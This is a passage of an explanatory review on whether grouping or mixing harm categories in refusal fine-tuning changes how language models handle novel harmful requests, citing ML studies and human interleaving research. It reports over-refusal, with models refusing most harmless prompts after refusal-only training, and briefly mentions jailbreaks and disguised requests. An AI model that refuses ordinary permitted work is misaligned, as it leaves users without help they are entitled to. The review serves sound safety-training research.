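# Grouping or Mixing Harm Types in Refusal Training: Effects on Novel Harmful Requests

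## Refusal training, harm categories and the order of examples

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests. Engineers pair each harmful request with a refusal or some other safe answer, then train the model further on the pairs. The requests usually come from a list of harm categories, such as fraud, malware, harassment or privacy violation. Engineers can group the examples by category, with all the fraud requests before all the malware requests, or alternate between categories, but they usually shuffle the examples at random. It is an open question whether the order affects how the model handles types of harm that were not in its training examples.

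### Training on refusals

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. What it assigns depends on its parameters, usually billions of adjustable numbers. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of refusal training, each example consists of a request $x$ and a target answer $y$, and the loss for the example is

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

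which is small when the model would probably have written the target answer anyway. The training program works out in which direction the parameters $\theta$ would have to move for the loss to fall fastest (the negative gradient) and moves them a little that way. The learning rate sets how far.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small training recipe that illustrates the remaining terms. Its training set has 80 harmful requests, paired in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions with helpful answers. The program processes two examples at a time and adds up the gradients from four such pairs before each parameter update, or step, so the effective batch is eight examples. One pass through all 160 examples, an epoch, takes 20 steps, and the recipe runs for three epochs, or 60 steps. The learning rate rises to 0.0002 over the first five steps and then falls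 linearly. A category that appeared only near the end of such a run would therefore get much smaller updates than one that appeared near the start.

Refusal training without harmless examples can cause severe over-refusal. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five Arabic-capable models on refusals alone. Three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth step, and the other two by the thirtieth. The proportions of the training mixture also affect safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and varied only the share of general-purpose data. Safety on held-out prompts stayed high up to a share of 30% and dropped from 40% on. A fair test of example order therefore has to hold the mixture constant.

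Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers. For each request the data contain a safe "chosen" answer $y^+$ and an unsafe "rejected" answer $y^-$. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, use the standard loss, which for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

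Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1 in their runs. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the expression in brackets becomes $\log 4$ and the loss falls to about 0.63. Standard DPO draws examples at random at every step.

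The chosen answers in preference data are not always refusals. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to check the preference pairs in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), and the model classed 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe. In that dataset, "chosen" means only the safer of two answers, and often both were harmful.

Some developers have since moved away from the flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes the method OpenAI had adopted for GPT-5, which bases training on the safety of the answer rather than, as in older training, the intent of the request. The model learns to answer directly, to give a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, or to refuse with a reason and suggest an alternative. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and is trained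 to favor those with a high reward $r = h \cdot s$, where helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ are both between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer therefore gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is.

"Refusal" here covers all of these safe responses to a harmful request, including the partial answer. Many measurements are narrower. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains one of ten fixed phrases, such as "i cannot" or "i apologize", and a safe completion could easily contain none of them. A response can also lack an effective refusal without being harmful. In an audit by Zbib and colleagues, 44 responses to harmful prompts lacked one. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine were mixed or leaky refusals, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user somewhere safe. The harmful response rate, which is the share of harmful test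 requests that the model answers harmfully, is therefore the more useful figure.

### Where the categories come from

A harm taxonomy is a list of harm categories with definitions. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has one of the better-known taxonomies, with twelve categories in three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The nonphysical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The "contextual" group contains sexual content and specialized advice (medical or legal, for instance), which are harmful in some applications and fine in others. *HarmProfile* (2026) is more detailed, with 15 categories and 57 subcategories.

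AILuminate and *HarmProfile* categorize harms differently. AILuminate puts hacking, fraud, drug crimes and the illegal manufacture of firearms together under nonviolent crimes, while *HarmProfile* has separate categories for fraud and cyber offences. If a model is trained on fraud requests and then tested on hacking requests, the test category is therefore new under *HarmProfile* but not under AILuminate.

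A single request can also belong to several categories. A request for help in breaking into an ex-partner's email account is a cybercrime, a privacy violation and quite possibly harassment. Ji and colleagues, who used 19 categories, found it hard to define categories that did not overlap, and reported a correlation of 0.55 between the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime. The labels for privacy violation and cybercrime were also correlated. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier data set with 14 categories, has a correlation of 0.408 between discrimination and hate speech, and its documentation warns that the categories are not exclusive.

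Data sets that need a single label per request assign it by rule. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a collection of prompts in Kazakh, labels each prompt by its main intent and includes a table of borderline cases. Bullying that involves racial slurs counts as racist content, while bullying that centres on physical assault counts as violence. AILuminate also assigns each prompt to one hazard, though its annotators may find that the response violates a different category or several.

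Because harm categories overlap, grouping training examples by category does not fully separate them. If someone trains a model on privacy requests and then on cybercrime requests, the privacy block probably contains some cybercrime requests too. For the same reason, a held-out category, which the experimenter removes from training and keeps for testing, may not be wholly new to the model.

### New wording, new categories and disguises

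A harmful request can differ from the training examples in more than one way, and the differences call for separate tests.

A request can use new wording to ask for a familiar kind of harm. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for phishing emails may receive such a request in slang or in a different script. Zbib and colleagues trained models on harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and tested them on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Refusal of harmful prompts rose in all five models, but none reached 90% and three stayed below 55%.

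A request can also be novel because its harm category is new. For example, a model trained to refuse requests involving fraud, malware and harassment might be asked for help with poaching. The request isn't disguised and may be plainly worded, but the model's training included no refusal examples about that kind of harm.

In a disguised request, the user hides the purpose. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full when the wording was neutral but refused when the wording sounded more malicious, although both versions asked for the same information. Jailbreaks, which are deliberate tricks for getting past a model's safety training, also count as disguised requests. MLCommons runs a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, but the ordinary AILuminate prompts also include mild disguises, such as a user who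 claims to be a safety researcher.

"Transfer" here means safe behaviour on harmful requests that differ from those in training, especially requests from held-out categories, which are the main concern. Published tests seldom isolate transfer to held-out categories. In the safety benchmarks that Kumar and colleagues call out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, 39% of prompts come from harm categories that each supply less than 5% of the training prompts. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, make up 2.1% of training prompts and 11.8% of test prompts. Results on such thinly covered categories are informative, but they are a weaker test of transfer than results on categories absent from training.

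### Three orders for one data set

Suppose a refusal data set has six requests in each of four categories: fraud (F), malware (M), harassment (H) and privacy violation (P). With four requests per batch, one epoch takes six steps.

| Order | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | FFFF | FFMM | MMMM | HHHH | HHPP | PPPP |
| Interleaved | FMHP | FMHP | FMHP | FMHP | FMHP | FMHP |
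| Random shuffle | HHPF | MFFM | PHMP | FPMM | HFPF | MHHP |

In blocked order, the model trains on every example of one category before starting the next. In interleaved order, the categories alternate in a regular pattern. A random shuffle also mixes the categories, but irregularly. With these numbers, a random batch contains all four only about one time in eight. Shuffling becomes more like interleaving as batches grow. A batch of 32 from a large data set with four equal categories would almost always include all four, but no batch of 32 could include all 57 of *HarmProfile*'s subcategories.

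The update depends on which examples are in a batch, but not on their order within it. The program combines the gradients of all the examples before it changes the parameters, so FMHP and PHMF produce the same update, aside from rounding. If the batch held all 24 requests, the orders in all three rows of the table would produce the same single step.

The order of batches can matter because the program computes each gradient using the parameters left by the previous step. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) models one step on a data set $D$ as $\theta - \eta g_D(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_D$ the gradient, and compares training on A and then B with training on B and then A. The block length, which is the number of steps on each data set before the switch, varies from one to 20. It depends on batch size as well as on the data. The six fraud requests in the table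 last a step and a half in batches of four, and would last three steps in batches of two. Batches of two also allow an intermediate arrangement, a repeating cycle of FF, MM, HH, PP, in which each batch contains only one category but the category changes from one batch to the next.

Order can also vary between stages, which are separate training runs done in sequence. A new stage may restart the learning-rate schedule, and some staged versions of DPO also replace the frozen reference model with the latest model. Making each harm category its own stage would therefore change several things besides the order. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) varies the order of stages, using all six orders of three different tasks. The main concern there is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new.

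Repeating the data blurs the distinction between blocked and interleaved orders. If the program runs through the blocked row three times, the model gets six fraud requests, then malware, harassment and privacy, and then fraud again. Over the whole run, this is an interleaved order with long blocks. Yang, Bean and colleagues (2024) noticed this problem when comparing blocked, interleaved and random orders in *Evaluating Fine-Tuning Efficiency of Human-Inspired Learning Strategies in Medical Question Answering*, so they switched off automatic shuffling and trained for a single epoch. The alternative is to repeat examples within each block, so that the model sees all 18 fraud presentations before any malware. They also tried this, with three repetitions per category, and got accuracy similar to that of a single pass. Refusal training often runs for more than one epoch (three in *Before Retrieval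 Begins*, five for standard DPO in Kumar and colleagues' experiments), so an engineer who sorted the file by category and changed no other settings would be comparing interleaving in long blocks with interleaving in short ones. The run would still end on the same category every time, which could give that category an advantage.

### Four answers, and little direct evidence

There are four main views about what category order does to transfer.

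- Mixing helps, because a model that meets different harms side by side has more reason to pick up what they have in common.
- Grouping helps, because a model that stays with one type of harm can learn it properly before it moves on.
- Category order matters little, at least under ordinary training conditions, and what the data contain matters far more.
- The order that counts runs by difficulty, from easy examples to hard or the reverse, and category is the wrong thing to sort by.

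Repeated literature searches, the latest in December 2026, found no experiment that varies only the order of harm categories in refusal data. Most of the arguments for these views were made about other subjects. Yang and colleagues took their reasons for both grouping and mixing from education research, where focusing on one topic is supposed to deepen understanding and returning to it regularly to improve retention. They tested the idea on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* analyzes training domains in general. Kumar and colleagues used safety data but sorted it by difficulty.

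*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) trained on three *BeaverTails* categories one after another (drugs and weapons, then animal abuse, then misinformation), with 1,000 harmful examples in each. The experiment tested whether a safety method remains effective over successive updates, and the paper's account of the experiment describes no run with the three categories mixed.

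Zbib and colleagues compared orders within refusal data, but only the order of harmless examples relative to refusals. Their training files put the harmless examples first, put the refusals first, alternated the two, or mixed them at random. Random order gave the best margin between refusal of harmful and of harmless prompts in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce among four options. They call this a null result, but it is a weak one, because the training software reshuffled the examples by default and the model may not have seen them in file order. In their most striking contrast, a Llama model trained with DPO refused 29.5% of harmless prompts when its file put harmless pairs first, against 74.8% when the file put harmful pairs first. With one run of each and the actual order again unknown, it is unclear whether order contributed to the difference.

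## The case for mixing harm types

Mixing harm types could discourage a model from learning narrow rules in place of a general one. During a long block of fraud requests, a model can lower its loss by refusing whenever the text mentions invoices, bank details or one-time passcodes. If a batch is split evenly among fraud, malware, harassment and privacy requests, that rule covers only a quarter of the examples. A rule that covers all of them has to depend on something broader, such as the requester's wish to hurt or exploit someone. That broader rule should also catch a plainly worded request for help with poaching, even if no training example mentioned wildlife.

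A blocked order also exposes the exceptions to the narrow rule, but not until the malware block begins. The case for mixing therefore also assumes that a model generalizes better when the exceptions appear from the start of training than when they appear many steps later. Most of the evidence for this assumption comes from experiments on people, who often learn categories better when the examples alternate, a result psychologists call the interleaving effect.

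### Learning to recognize painters

The best-known demonstration is *Learning Concepts and Categories* (2008), by the psychologists Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork. Brunmair and Richter (2019) describe its design in *Similarity matters*. Participants studied six landscapes by each of 12 painters. Each painting was shown for three seconds with the painter's name below it. Six of the painters each had a block to themselves, containing all six of their paintings. The other six painters shared six mixed blocks, each with one painting by each of them. Both kinds of block were spread over the whole session. Participants then saw new paintings by the same 12 painters and identified who had painted each one. They were more accurate for the painters they had studied in mixed blocks.

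Participants had to work out the styles from examples alone. Everyone studied under both arrangements and had the same time with every painting, so differences between groups of people cannot explain the result.

The effect can be large. Ge, Li and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Mechanism Underlying the Interleaving Effect in Category Induction*, repeated the procedure with 29 students at a Chinese university. The students named the right painter for 43% of the new paintings after mixed study and for 16% after blocked study. Guessing among 12 names would give about 8%, so the students had learned rather little from blocked study.

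The test used new paintings by painters the participants had already studied, so the equivalent in refusal training would be a test of new wording in familiar harm categories. A painting by an unstudied painter would have had no correct answer in this design.

### Where interleaving helps people and where it does not

Brunmair and Richter pooled 59 papers on the interleaving effect, with 238 effect sizes from 158 samples and 8,466 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the two conditions' mean scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The overall mean was 0.42 in favor of interleaving (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.50). If scores follow a bell curve, an average learner in the interleaved condition would score higher than about 66% of learners in the blocked condition.

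That mean hides large differences between materials. Positive numbers in the table favor interleaving and negative ones favor blocking.

| Material | Effect sizes | Mean *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 70 | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Tastes | 3 | 0.57 | −0.11 to 1.26 |
| Naturalistic photographs | 19 | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Mathematical tasks | 45 | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
| Artificial pictures | 63 | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.44 |
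| Expository texts | 25 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 |
| Words | 13 | −0.39 | −0.64 to −0.14 |

Harmful requests are short texts, and the two verbal materials are at the bottom of the table, which makes it harder to apply the painting result to refusal training. However, the evidence on words is limited and comes from unusual tasks. In one, participants had to discover that words such as "eagle" belonged to a category like "can fly"; in another, they learned French pronunciation rules. Brunmair and Richter warn that the tasks, rather than the use of words, may have produced the advantage for blocking.

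Studies of expository text have produced inconsistent results. Interleaving helped people learning to distinguish psychological disorders by reading case studies, but it made no difference when students read one text on the immune system and another on female reproduction. The case studies are more like refusal data because they are short, varied examples of different types.

Similarity may explain part of the variation. Five raters judged how alike the items were within and between categories for 71 sets of materials. Using these ratings in a regression, Brunmair and Richter found that interleaving helped more when the categories resembled each other (a coefficient of 0.41). This would favor mixing harm types that overlap, such as economic crime and white-collar crime. But the coefficient dropped to 0.22 when they controlled for the type of material, and to a non-significant 0.08 when they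 included twelve outlying effects they had left out of the main analysis.

Interleaving helped less when the items within a category were alike, a result that is harder to interpret. Brunmair and Richter count it as support for their preferred theory, which holds that interleaving draws attention to differences and blocking draws attention to similarities. But as they stated the theory earlier, such similarity should have made interleaving more useful.

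Some studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished. A standard correction, which estimates the missing studies from asymmetry in the published results, lowers the overall effect to 0.29. That could be too low, because real differences between materials can produce the same asymmetry. When Brunmair and Richter applied the correction to each type of material separately, they found signs of missing studies only for artificial pictures.

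The meta-analysis also provides some support for mixing. In 31 studies that tested people on both old and new examples, the benefit of interleaving did not differ significantly between the two. Participants had apparently learned something about the categories as well as which name went with which picture.

### Physics homework and unfamiliar sequences

Sorting pictures is a limited kind of learning. Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, tried interleaving on the homework of 350 students in two lecture sections of an introductory course. One section had blocked homework and the other had interleaved homework for four weeks, then they swapped for the next four. In each stage, both sections worked through the same 84 problems. A blocked assignment typically had three topics, with three similar problems in a row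 on each. An interleaved assignment usually had nine topics with one problem each, and the second and third problems on a topic came in later assignments.

Each stage ended with a surprise test of three problems, all harder than the homework. Two of them required students to combine two topics. A comparable test for a refusal-trained model might be a request that combines two harm types from its training, such as malware written for a fraud scheme.

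On the first test, the interleaved section averaged 54% and the blocked section 43%. The sections then swapped roles, and on the second test the interleaved section averaged 47% and the blocked section 27%. The effect sizes were 0.40 and 0.91 (Cohen's *d*, nearly the same scale as *g*), and median scores were 50% and 125% higher after interleaving. Each section did better when its homework was interleaved, so a difference in ability between the sections cannot account for both results. The effects were smaller on the strictest measure, fully correct answers, at 0.25 and 0.40.

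During the homework, students had done better with the blocked order, getting 74% of blocked problems right against 69% of interleaved ones in the first stage, and 76% against 67% in the second. They also tended to think they had learned less from the interleaved assignments. *Model Human Learners* (2025) describes the same reversal in an experiment by Patel, Liu and Koedinger (2016), in which 79 students practised fraction arithmetic. *Model Human Learners* (2025) also reports that the "interleaved" group worked in a fully random order, so the result supports random shuffling as much as regular alternation.

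If fine-tuning behaves similarly, training loss would be a poor guide to whether grouping or mixing works better. Loss can fall quickly within a block of one harm type because the examples are alike, regardless of how the model handles other requests.

The physics experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing topics. The interleaved homework also spread each topic over several assignments, and students probably last practised each topic closer to the test. Either change could have helped even if putting different topics side by side did not.

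Schorn and Knowlton (2021), in *Interleaved practice benefits implicit sequence learning and transfer*, came closer to testing people on something new. Participants watched four circles on a screen and pressed the matching key whenever one lit up. They did not know that the lights followed three repeating sequences of eight positions. Everyone practised each sequence 80 times, either in separate blocks or interleaved over 240 trials. In the second experiment, participants returned the next day and were tested on three sequences they had never practised.

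People who trained on interleaved sequences did better on the new ones, even if they reported noticing no sequence. The order of the test affected only people with blocked training, who did worse when the new sequences were interleaved.

This is the nearest human counterpart to a held-out harm category, though the new sequences were fairly similar to the old ones, using the same four keys twice each. Part of the advantage may also have come from practice at switching between sequences, which would not help a model that answers each test prompt separately. Earlier results on motor skills were more mixed. In a study by Hodges and colleagues, which Schorn and Knowlton cite, random practice helped people learn three new skills a day later but did not affect how well they retained them.

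### Contrast or spacing

Psychologists have two main explanations for the interleaving effect. According to the discriminative-contrast hypothesis, which Kang and Pashler put forward in 2012, people notice what distinguishes two categories more easily when they see examples of both one after the other. Seeing a Seurat next to a Braque, for example, makes it easier to notice what is distinctive about Seurat's style. The other explanation is that interleaving puts time between one Seurat and the next, and people usually remember material better when they space out their practice.

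The spacing effect is itself well established. In *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (2025), Murray, Horner and Göbel pooled 27 studies of mathematics learning that compared practice over several sessions with the same amount of practice in one. The mean benefit of spacing was *g* = 0.28. It was 0.43 when students learned a procedure in isolation and 0.24 when the practice was part of a course. An older meta-analysis across many subjects had found 0.46. The course studies isolate spacing less well, because a teacher who spreads out the practice on each topic usually mixes topics too.

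Researchers disagree about why spacing works. Murray and colleagues list three leading explanations: that recalling an earlier encounter strengthens the memory of it, that people process immediate repetitions less thoroughly, and that practice at different times links the material to more varied contexts.

Kang and Pashler separated the effect of spacing from that of contrast by putting gaps between paintings by the same artist without showing anyone else's work in between. Schorn and Knowlton report that participants in that study learned the styles better from interleaved paintings than from blocked paintings with gaps. According to Ge and colleagues, the gaps alone had almost no effect on learning. For paintings, then, seeing other artists' work in between seems to matter more than the passage of time.

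Brunmair and Richter looked at the same question across studies, using 17 effect sizes from experiments that varied the time between items. The interleaving effect was 0.73 when items followed each other immediately, 0.51 when a distracting item came between them, and 0.22 with gaps of 10 or 30 seconds, which was not distinguishable from zero. They take this as support for contrast, arguing that a long gap makes it harder to compare one item with the next. But the trend alone also fits the spacing account, because gaps space out the blocked items too, which could improve blocked learning and shrink the difference. Kang and Pashler's result is more informative because it shows that, for paintings, gaps did little to help the blocked condition.

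Ge and colleagues tested another possibility, that people stop paying attention when they see similar paintings one after another. They used an eye tracker to measure how long participants looked at each item. Total looking time did not differ between blocked and interleaved study, and looking time did not decline overall during a block. In a separate experiment, they varied how strongly the arrangement brought out contrasts between painters, and participants learned best in the high-contrast condition.

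Mathematics may work differently. Ge and colleagues describe a study in which students calculated the volumes of solids and gained about as much from a "remote" interleaved schedule as from the standard one, which suggests that spacing was the main cause of the gains. Murray and colleagues interpret the research on mathematics as showing that both spacing and interleaving help.

The two explanations have different consequences for refusal training. If spacing explains the benefit of mixing, the model is less likely to lose what it learned about fraud because it keeps returning to fraud while it learns about other harms. That should help mainly with categories in the training data. It is less clear how spacing would help with a category the model never trained on, unless blocked training also erodes something that all refusals share.

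Contrast also applies less directly to refusal training. A participant in the painting experiment has to tell Seurat from Braque, but a model can refuse fraud and malware requests without telling them apart. It does need to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, for example a request to write ransomware from a question about how ransomware spreads. An engineer can put such pairs in the same batch whether the harm types are grouped or mixed. Contrast therefore favors mixing only if it helps the model avoid the narrow rules described earlier. For example, a rule of refusing requests that mention money would not explain the refusals in a batch that contains both fraud and malware requests.

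### Two early tests on language models

The closest published evidence comes from two comparisons of blocked, interleaved and shuffled fine-tuning. Both are early results on models now several generations old, and both test knowledge and reasoning rather than refusal.

Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 66,000 synthetic questions and answers from 45 school and university subjects. A chatbot wrote them from templates at three levels of difficulty: remembering a concept, understanding it and applying it. The study compared different orders of the same data, with the same training settings. The table gives the scores on three of the nine benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

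| Order | Subjects | Difficulty | MMLU | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | Alternate | Rises once over the whole sequence | 57.74 | 47.44 | 51.80 |
| Blocked | One at a time | Rises within each subject | 55.63 | 43.27 | 48.60 |
| Spiral | Alternate | Goes up and down repeatedly | 54.46 | 41.25 | 49.00 |
| Random shuffle | Mixed | No pattern | 54.76 | 42.57 | 49.40 |
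| No fine-tuning | – | – | 54.99 | 39.91 | 48.00 |

The interleaved order beat the blocked and shuffled orders on all nine benchmarks, by two to three points on MMLU. But it differs from them in two ways, alternating the subjects and moving steadily from easy to hard. Lee and colleagues present the combination as having the benefits of both, so they had no reason to test the two separately.

The steady rise in difficulty, or its combination with alternation, seems a more likely cause of the gain than alternation alone. If mixing subjects were enough, the spiral and random orders should have improved on the blocked order too, but both scored below it on MMLU and TruthfulQA and only slightly above it on OpenBookQA.

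Batch size may have contributed. Lee and colleagues suggest that large batches break up orders with a local structure and leave each batch biased towards some of the material, while their interleaved order still includes every subject in every batch. They also trained for five epochs, which would reduce the difference between blocking and interleaving if every epoch repeated the same sequence.

The results also call for some caution, because the tables give one score for each order and don't show how much scores vary between runs. The shuffled model's score on the HellaSwag benchmark is 79.31 in one table and 81.89 in another. Lee and colleagues expected the benefit of ordering to shrink with larger models or longer training, but left that question for later work.

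The experiment is further from refusal training than its subject matter alone would suggest, because Lee and colleagues deliberately removed refusals from the training set. While cleaning the data, they searched for stock phrases such as "As an AI" and deleted the answers that contained them.

Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because their plain blocked and interleaved orders did not depend on difficulty. They trained four models, from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) to Llama 2 13B, on the 874 Polish exam questions, which fall into ten medical categories. They tested each model on unseen questions from the same exam and on two other medical question sets. Accuracy was 38.07% after interleaving, 37.47% after blocking and 37.41% after random shuffling, averaged over all models and tests, with five runs of each combination.

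On average, interleaving scored 0.6 of a percentage point higher than blocking. About half of that gain came from TinyLlama, which scored 21.74% after interleaving and 20.47% after blocking. Guessing among the prompt's five options would score about 20%, so the model that gained most was barely above chance. The other three models gained about 0.4 of a point on average, and one of them, Llama 2 13B, scored 0.04 of a point higher after blocking.

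The differences between test sets are more encouraging for this view. Interleaving beat blocking by 0.19 points on the exam that supplied the training questions, and by 0.59 and 1.02 points on the other two sets. If mixing encourages a model to learn something more general, it should help most on questions unlike the training data. But three small differences are weak evidence of this, and all three sets contained only medical questions.

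Yang and colleagues' design leaves several other explanations open. They kept the order of the categories the same in every run, so a good or bad sequence would look like an effect of blocking. The learning rate also fell steadily from the first step, which affected the categories unequally in a blocked run but not in an interleaved one. Finally, they tuned the learning rate and batch size on the shuffled order, and those settings may not have suited the blocked one.

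It is also odd that random shuffling did no better than blocking, since it mixes the categories too. Each update for the larger models used eight questions, so if the ten categories were of equal size, a random batch would contain about six of them, rather than the single category in a block. Perhaps regular alternation has some advantage over a random mixture, or perhaps differences of this size are mostly noise.

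Two further experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that interleaving's lead over blocking was probably noise. When they replaced the exam's categories with clusters of similar questions, the average lead fell to about a quarter of a point. All of it came from TinyLlama; the other three models did equally well with both orders or slightly better with blocking. They also trained Mistral 7B, the best of the four, on 11,400 questions from another medical data set. Accuracy was 45.76% for interleaving, 45.72% for blocking and 45.54% for shuffling.

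### Stronger evidence, mostly about forgetting

*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, has since found a clear advantage for interleaving. It reports 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. To compare orders, the researchers trained models on pairs of competition mathematics skills, either one after the other or both together. Interleaving did better for all six pairs, and in 17 of the 18 combinations of pair and random seed, with an average advantage of 4.8 percentage points.

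Chen and colleagues attribute 76% of that advantage to the blocked models forgetting some of the skill they learned first. That leaves a little over one point for everything else, including any better grasp of what the two skills have in common. Their score also covers the skills that the models trained on, so it measures how well a model keeps what it was taught. It provides little evidence about a third skill that was in neither half of the data.

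The same pattern appears in a very different kind of network. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) compares interleaved and blocked training on three robot tasks (pushing, hitting and stacking). Blocked training did worse in all six possible task orders because performance on earlier tasks fell as the network learned later ones.

These results are a good reason to avoid long, unrepeated blocks in refusal training if the model has to handle every category in its training data. They support the claim about held-out categories only indirectly. A model that has partly forgotten how to refuse fraud requests might also be worse at refusing requests in a related held-out category, but neither experiment tests this.

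How finely an engineer has to mix the data may depend on the learning rate. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems written in two incompatible conventions, and varied the order from complete blocking to mixing within each batch. With a learning rate that decayed over the run, the mixed orders all produced between 41% and 49% of their correct answers in one of the conventions, whether the data switched at every step or every 54 steps. The fully blocked order produced 87%. With a constant learning rate, the mixed orders differed more from one another, and longer blocks had a larger effect.

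Training order in Chen's experiment affected which convention the model used far more than how many problems it could solve. Refusal data can also contain conflicting conventions, for instance if the malware examples have flat refusals and the self-harm examples have supportive answers with advice on where to get help. If harm types behave like the conventions in Chen's experiment, a blocked run that ended on malware could leave the model inclined to give flat refusals everywhere, including to types of harm it had never seen.

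## The case for grouping harm types

Interleaving helps people on average, but in some experiments learners did better when they studied one category at a time, usually when the members of each category differed greatly from one another. Harm types can also have very different members. A phishing email, a forged invoice and a fake charity appeal are all fraud, yet they have few words in common. Someone who sees several in a row may more easily notice that each one deceives a person for money. A separate argument for grouping comes from machine learning, where batches of similar examples give more consistent updates.

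### Noticing what varied examples share

The psychologists Paulo Carvalho and Robert Goldstone explain the human results by attention. In *Effects of interleaved and blocked study on delayed test of category learning generalization* (2014), they propose that learners compare each example with the one before it, attending to what the two have in common if they belong to the same category and to how they differ if they don't. Over many trials, blocked study should therefore make shared features stand out, and interleaved study should do the same for distinguishing features.

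Whether it is better to alternate between categories or show several examples of one in a row depends on the categories. Alligators and crocodiles look much alike, so the hard part is telling them apart, and alternating between them should help. The members of a category such as "animal" vary so much that the hard part is seeing what they share, and seeing several in a row should help. Hughes and Thomas (2021) say more generally in their review, *Visual category learning*, that a technique works to the extent that it helps with the hardest part of the task.

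Carvalho and Goldstone (2013), in *Putting category learning in order*, tested this with drawings of blobs, which they told students were alien cells. All members of a species shared one stretch of outline. In the high-similarity set, the rest of the outline was also much the same, both within and across species. In the low-similarity set, members of a species shared only the defining stretch, and members of different species shared nothing. Students saw a cell for half a second, assigned it to one of three species and learned the right answer. After 288 such trials, they sorted 24 old cells and 24 new ones without feedback.

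The species changed on 25% of trials in the blocked condition and on 75% in the interleaved one. A "block" therefore averaged about four cells, and students kept returning to every species. Training a model on all the fraud requests and then never showing it fraud again would be a much more extreme form of blocking.

The table gives accuracy on new items. Hughes and Thomas compiled the figures, estimating Carvalho and Goldstone's from graphs. The figures also include a similar experiment by Zulkiply and Burt.

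| Experiment | Similarity | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and Goldstone, experiment 1 | Low | 68% | 58% |
| | High | 47% | 59% |
| Experiment 2, previous cell still on screen | Low | 65% | 63% |
| | High | 56% | 73% |
| Experiment 3, one cell at a time | Low | 63% | 57% |
| Experiment 3, previous cell still on screen | Low | 57% | 47% |
| Zulkiply and Burt | Low | 51% | 33% |
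| | High | 22% | 44% |

In the first experiment, the better order depended on similarity (*p* = 0.004, *d* = 0.76). That test compares the two sets, so it does not establish that blocking's ten-point lead on the low-similarity set is reliable by itself. The lead almost disappeared in the second experiment. In the third, which used only low-similarity cells, blocking was ahead overall (*p* = 0.02).

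In 2014, Carvalho and Goldstone tested 113 students on the same kind of cells, immediately and a day later. Interleaving was better for the high-similarity species, but neither order had an overall advantage for the low-similarity ones, so the earlier advantage for blocking was not replicated. Interleaving probably loses much of its benefit when categories are varied and easy to tell apart. It is less certain that blocking does better in those cases, although Zulkiply and Burt's 18-point difference is hard to dismiss.

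Carvalho and Goldstone's two sets also differ in both the similarity within species and the similarity between species. Brunmair and Richter's meta-analysis separated these two factors and found that interleaving helped less when the members of a category were alike, which is the opposite of what the attention account predicts.

If the account is right, whether to group or mix depends on the harm types. Grouping might suit weapons and harassment, which are easy to tell apart and each include varied examples. Mixing would still be better for types that overlap, such as economic and white-collar crime.

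### Looking for a rule or memorizing

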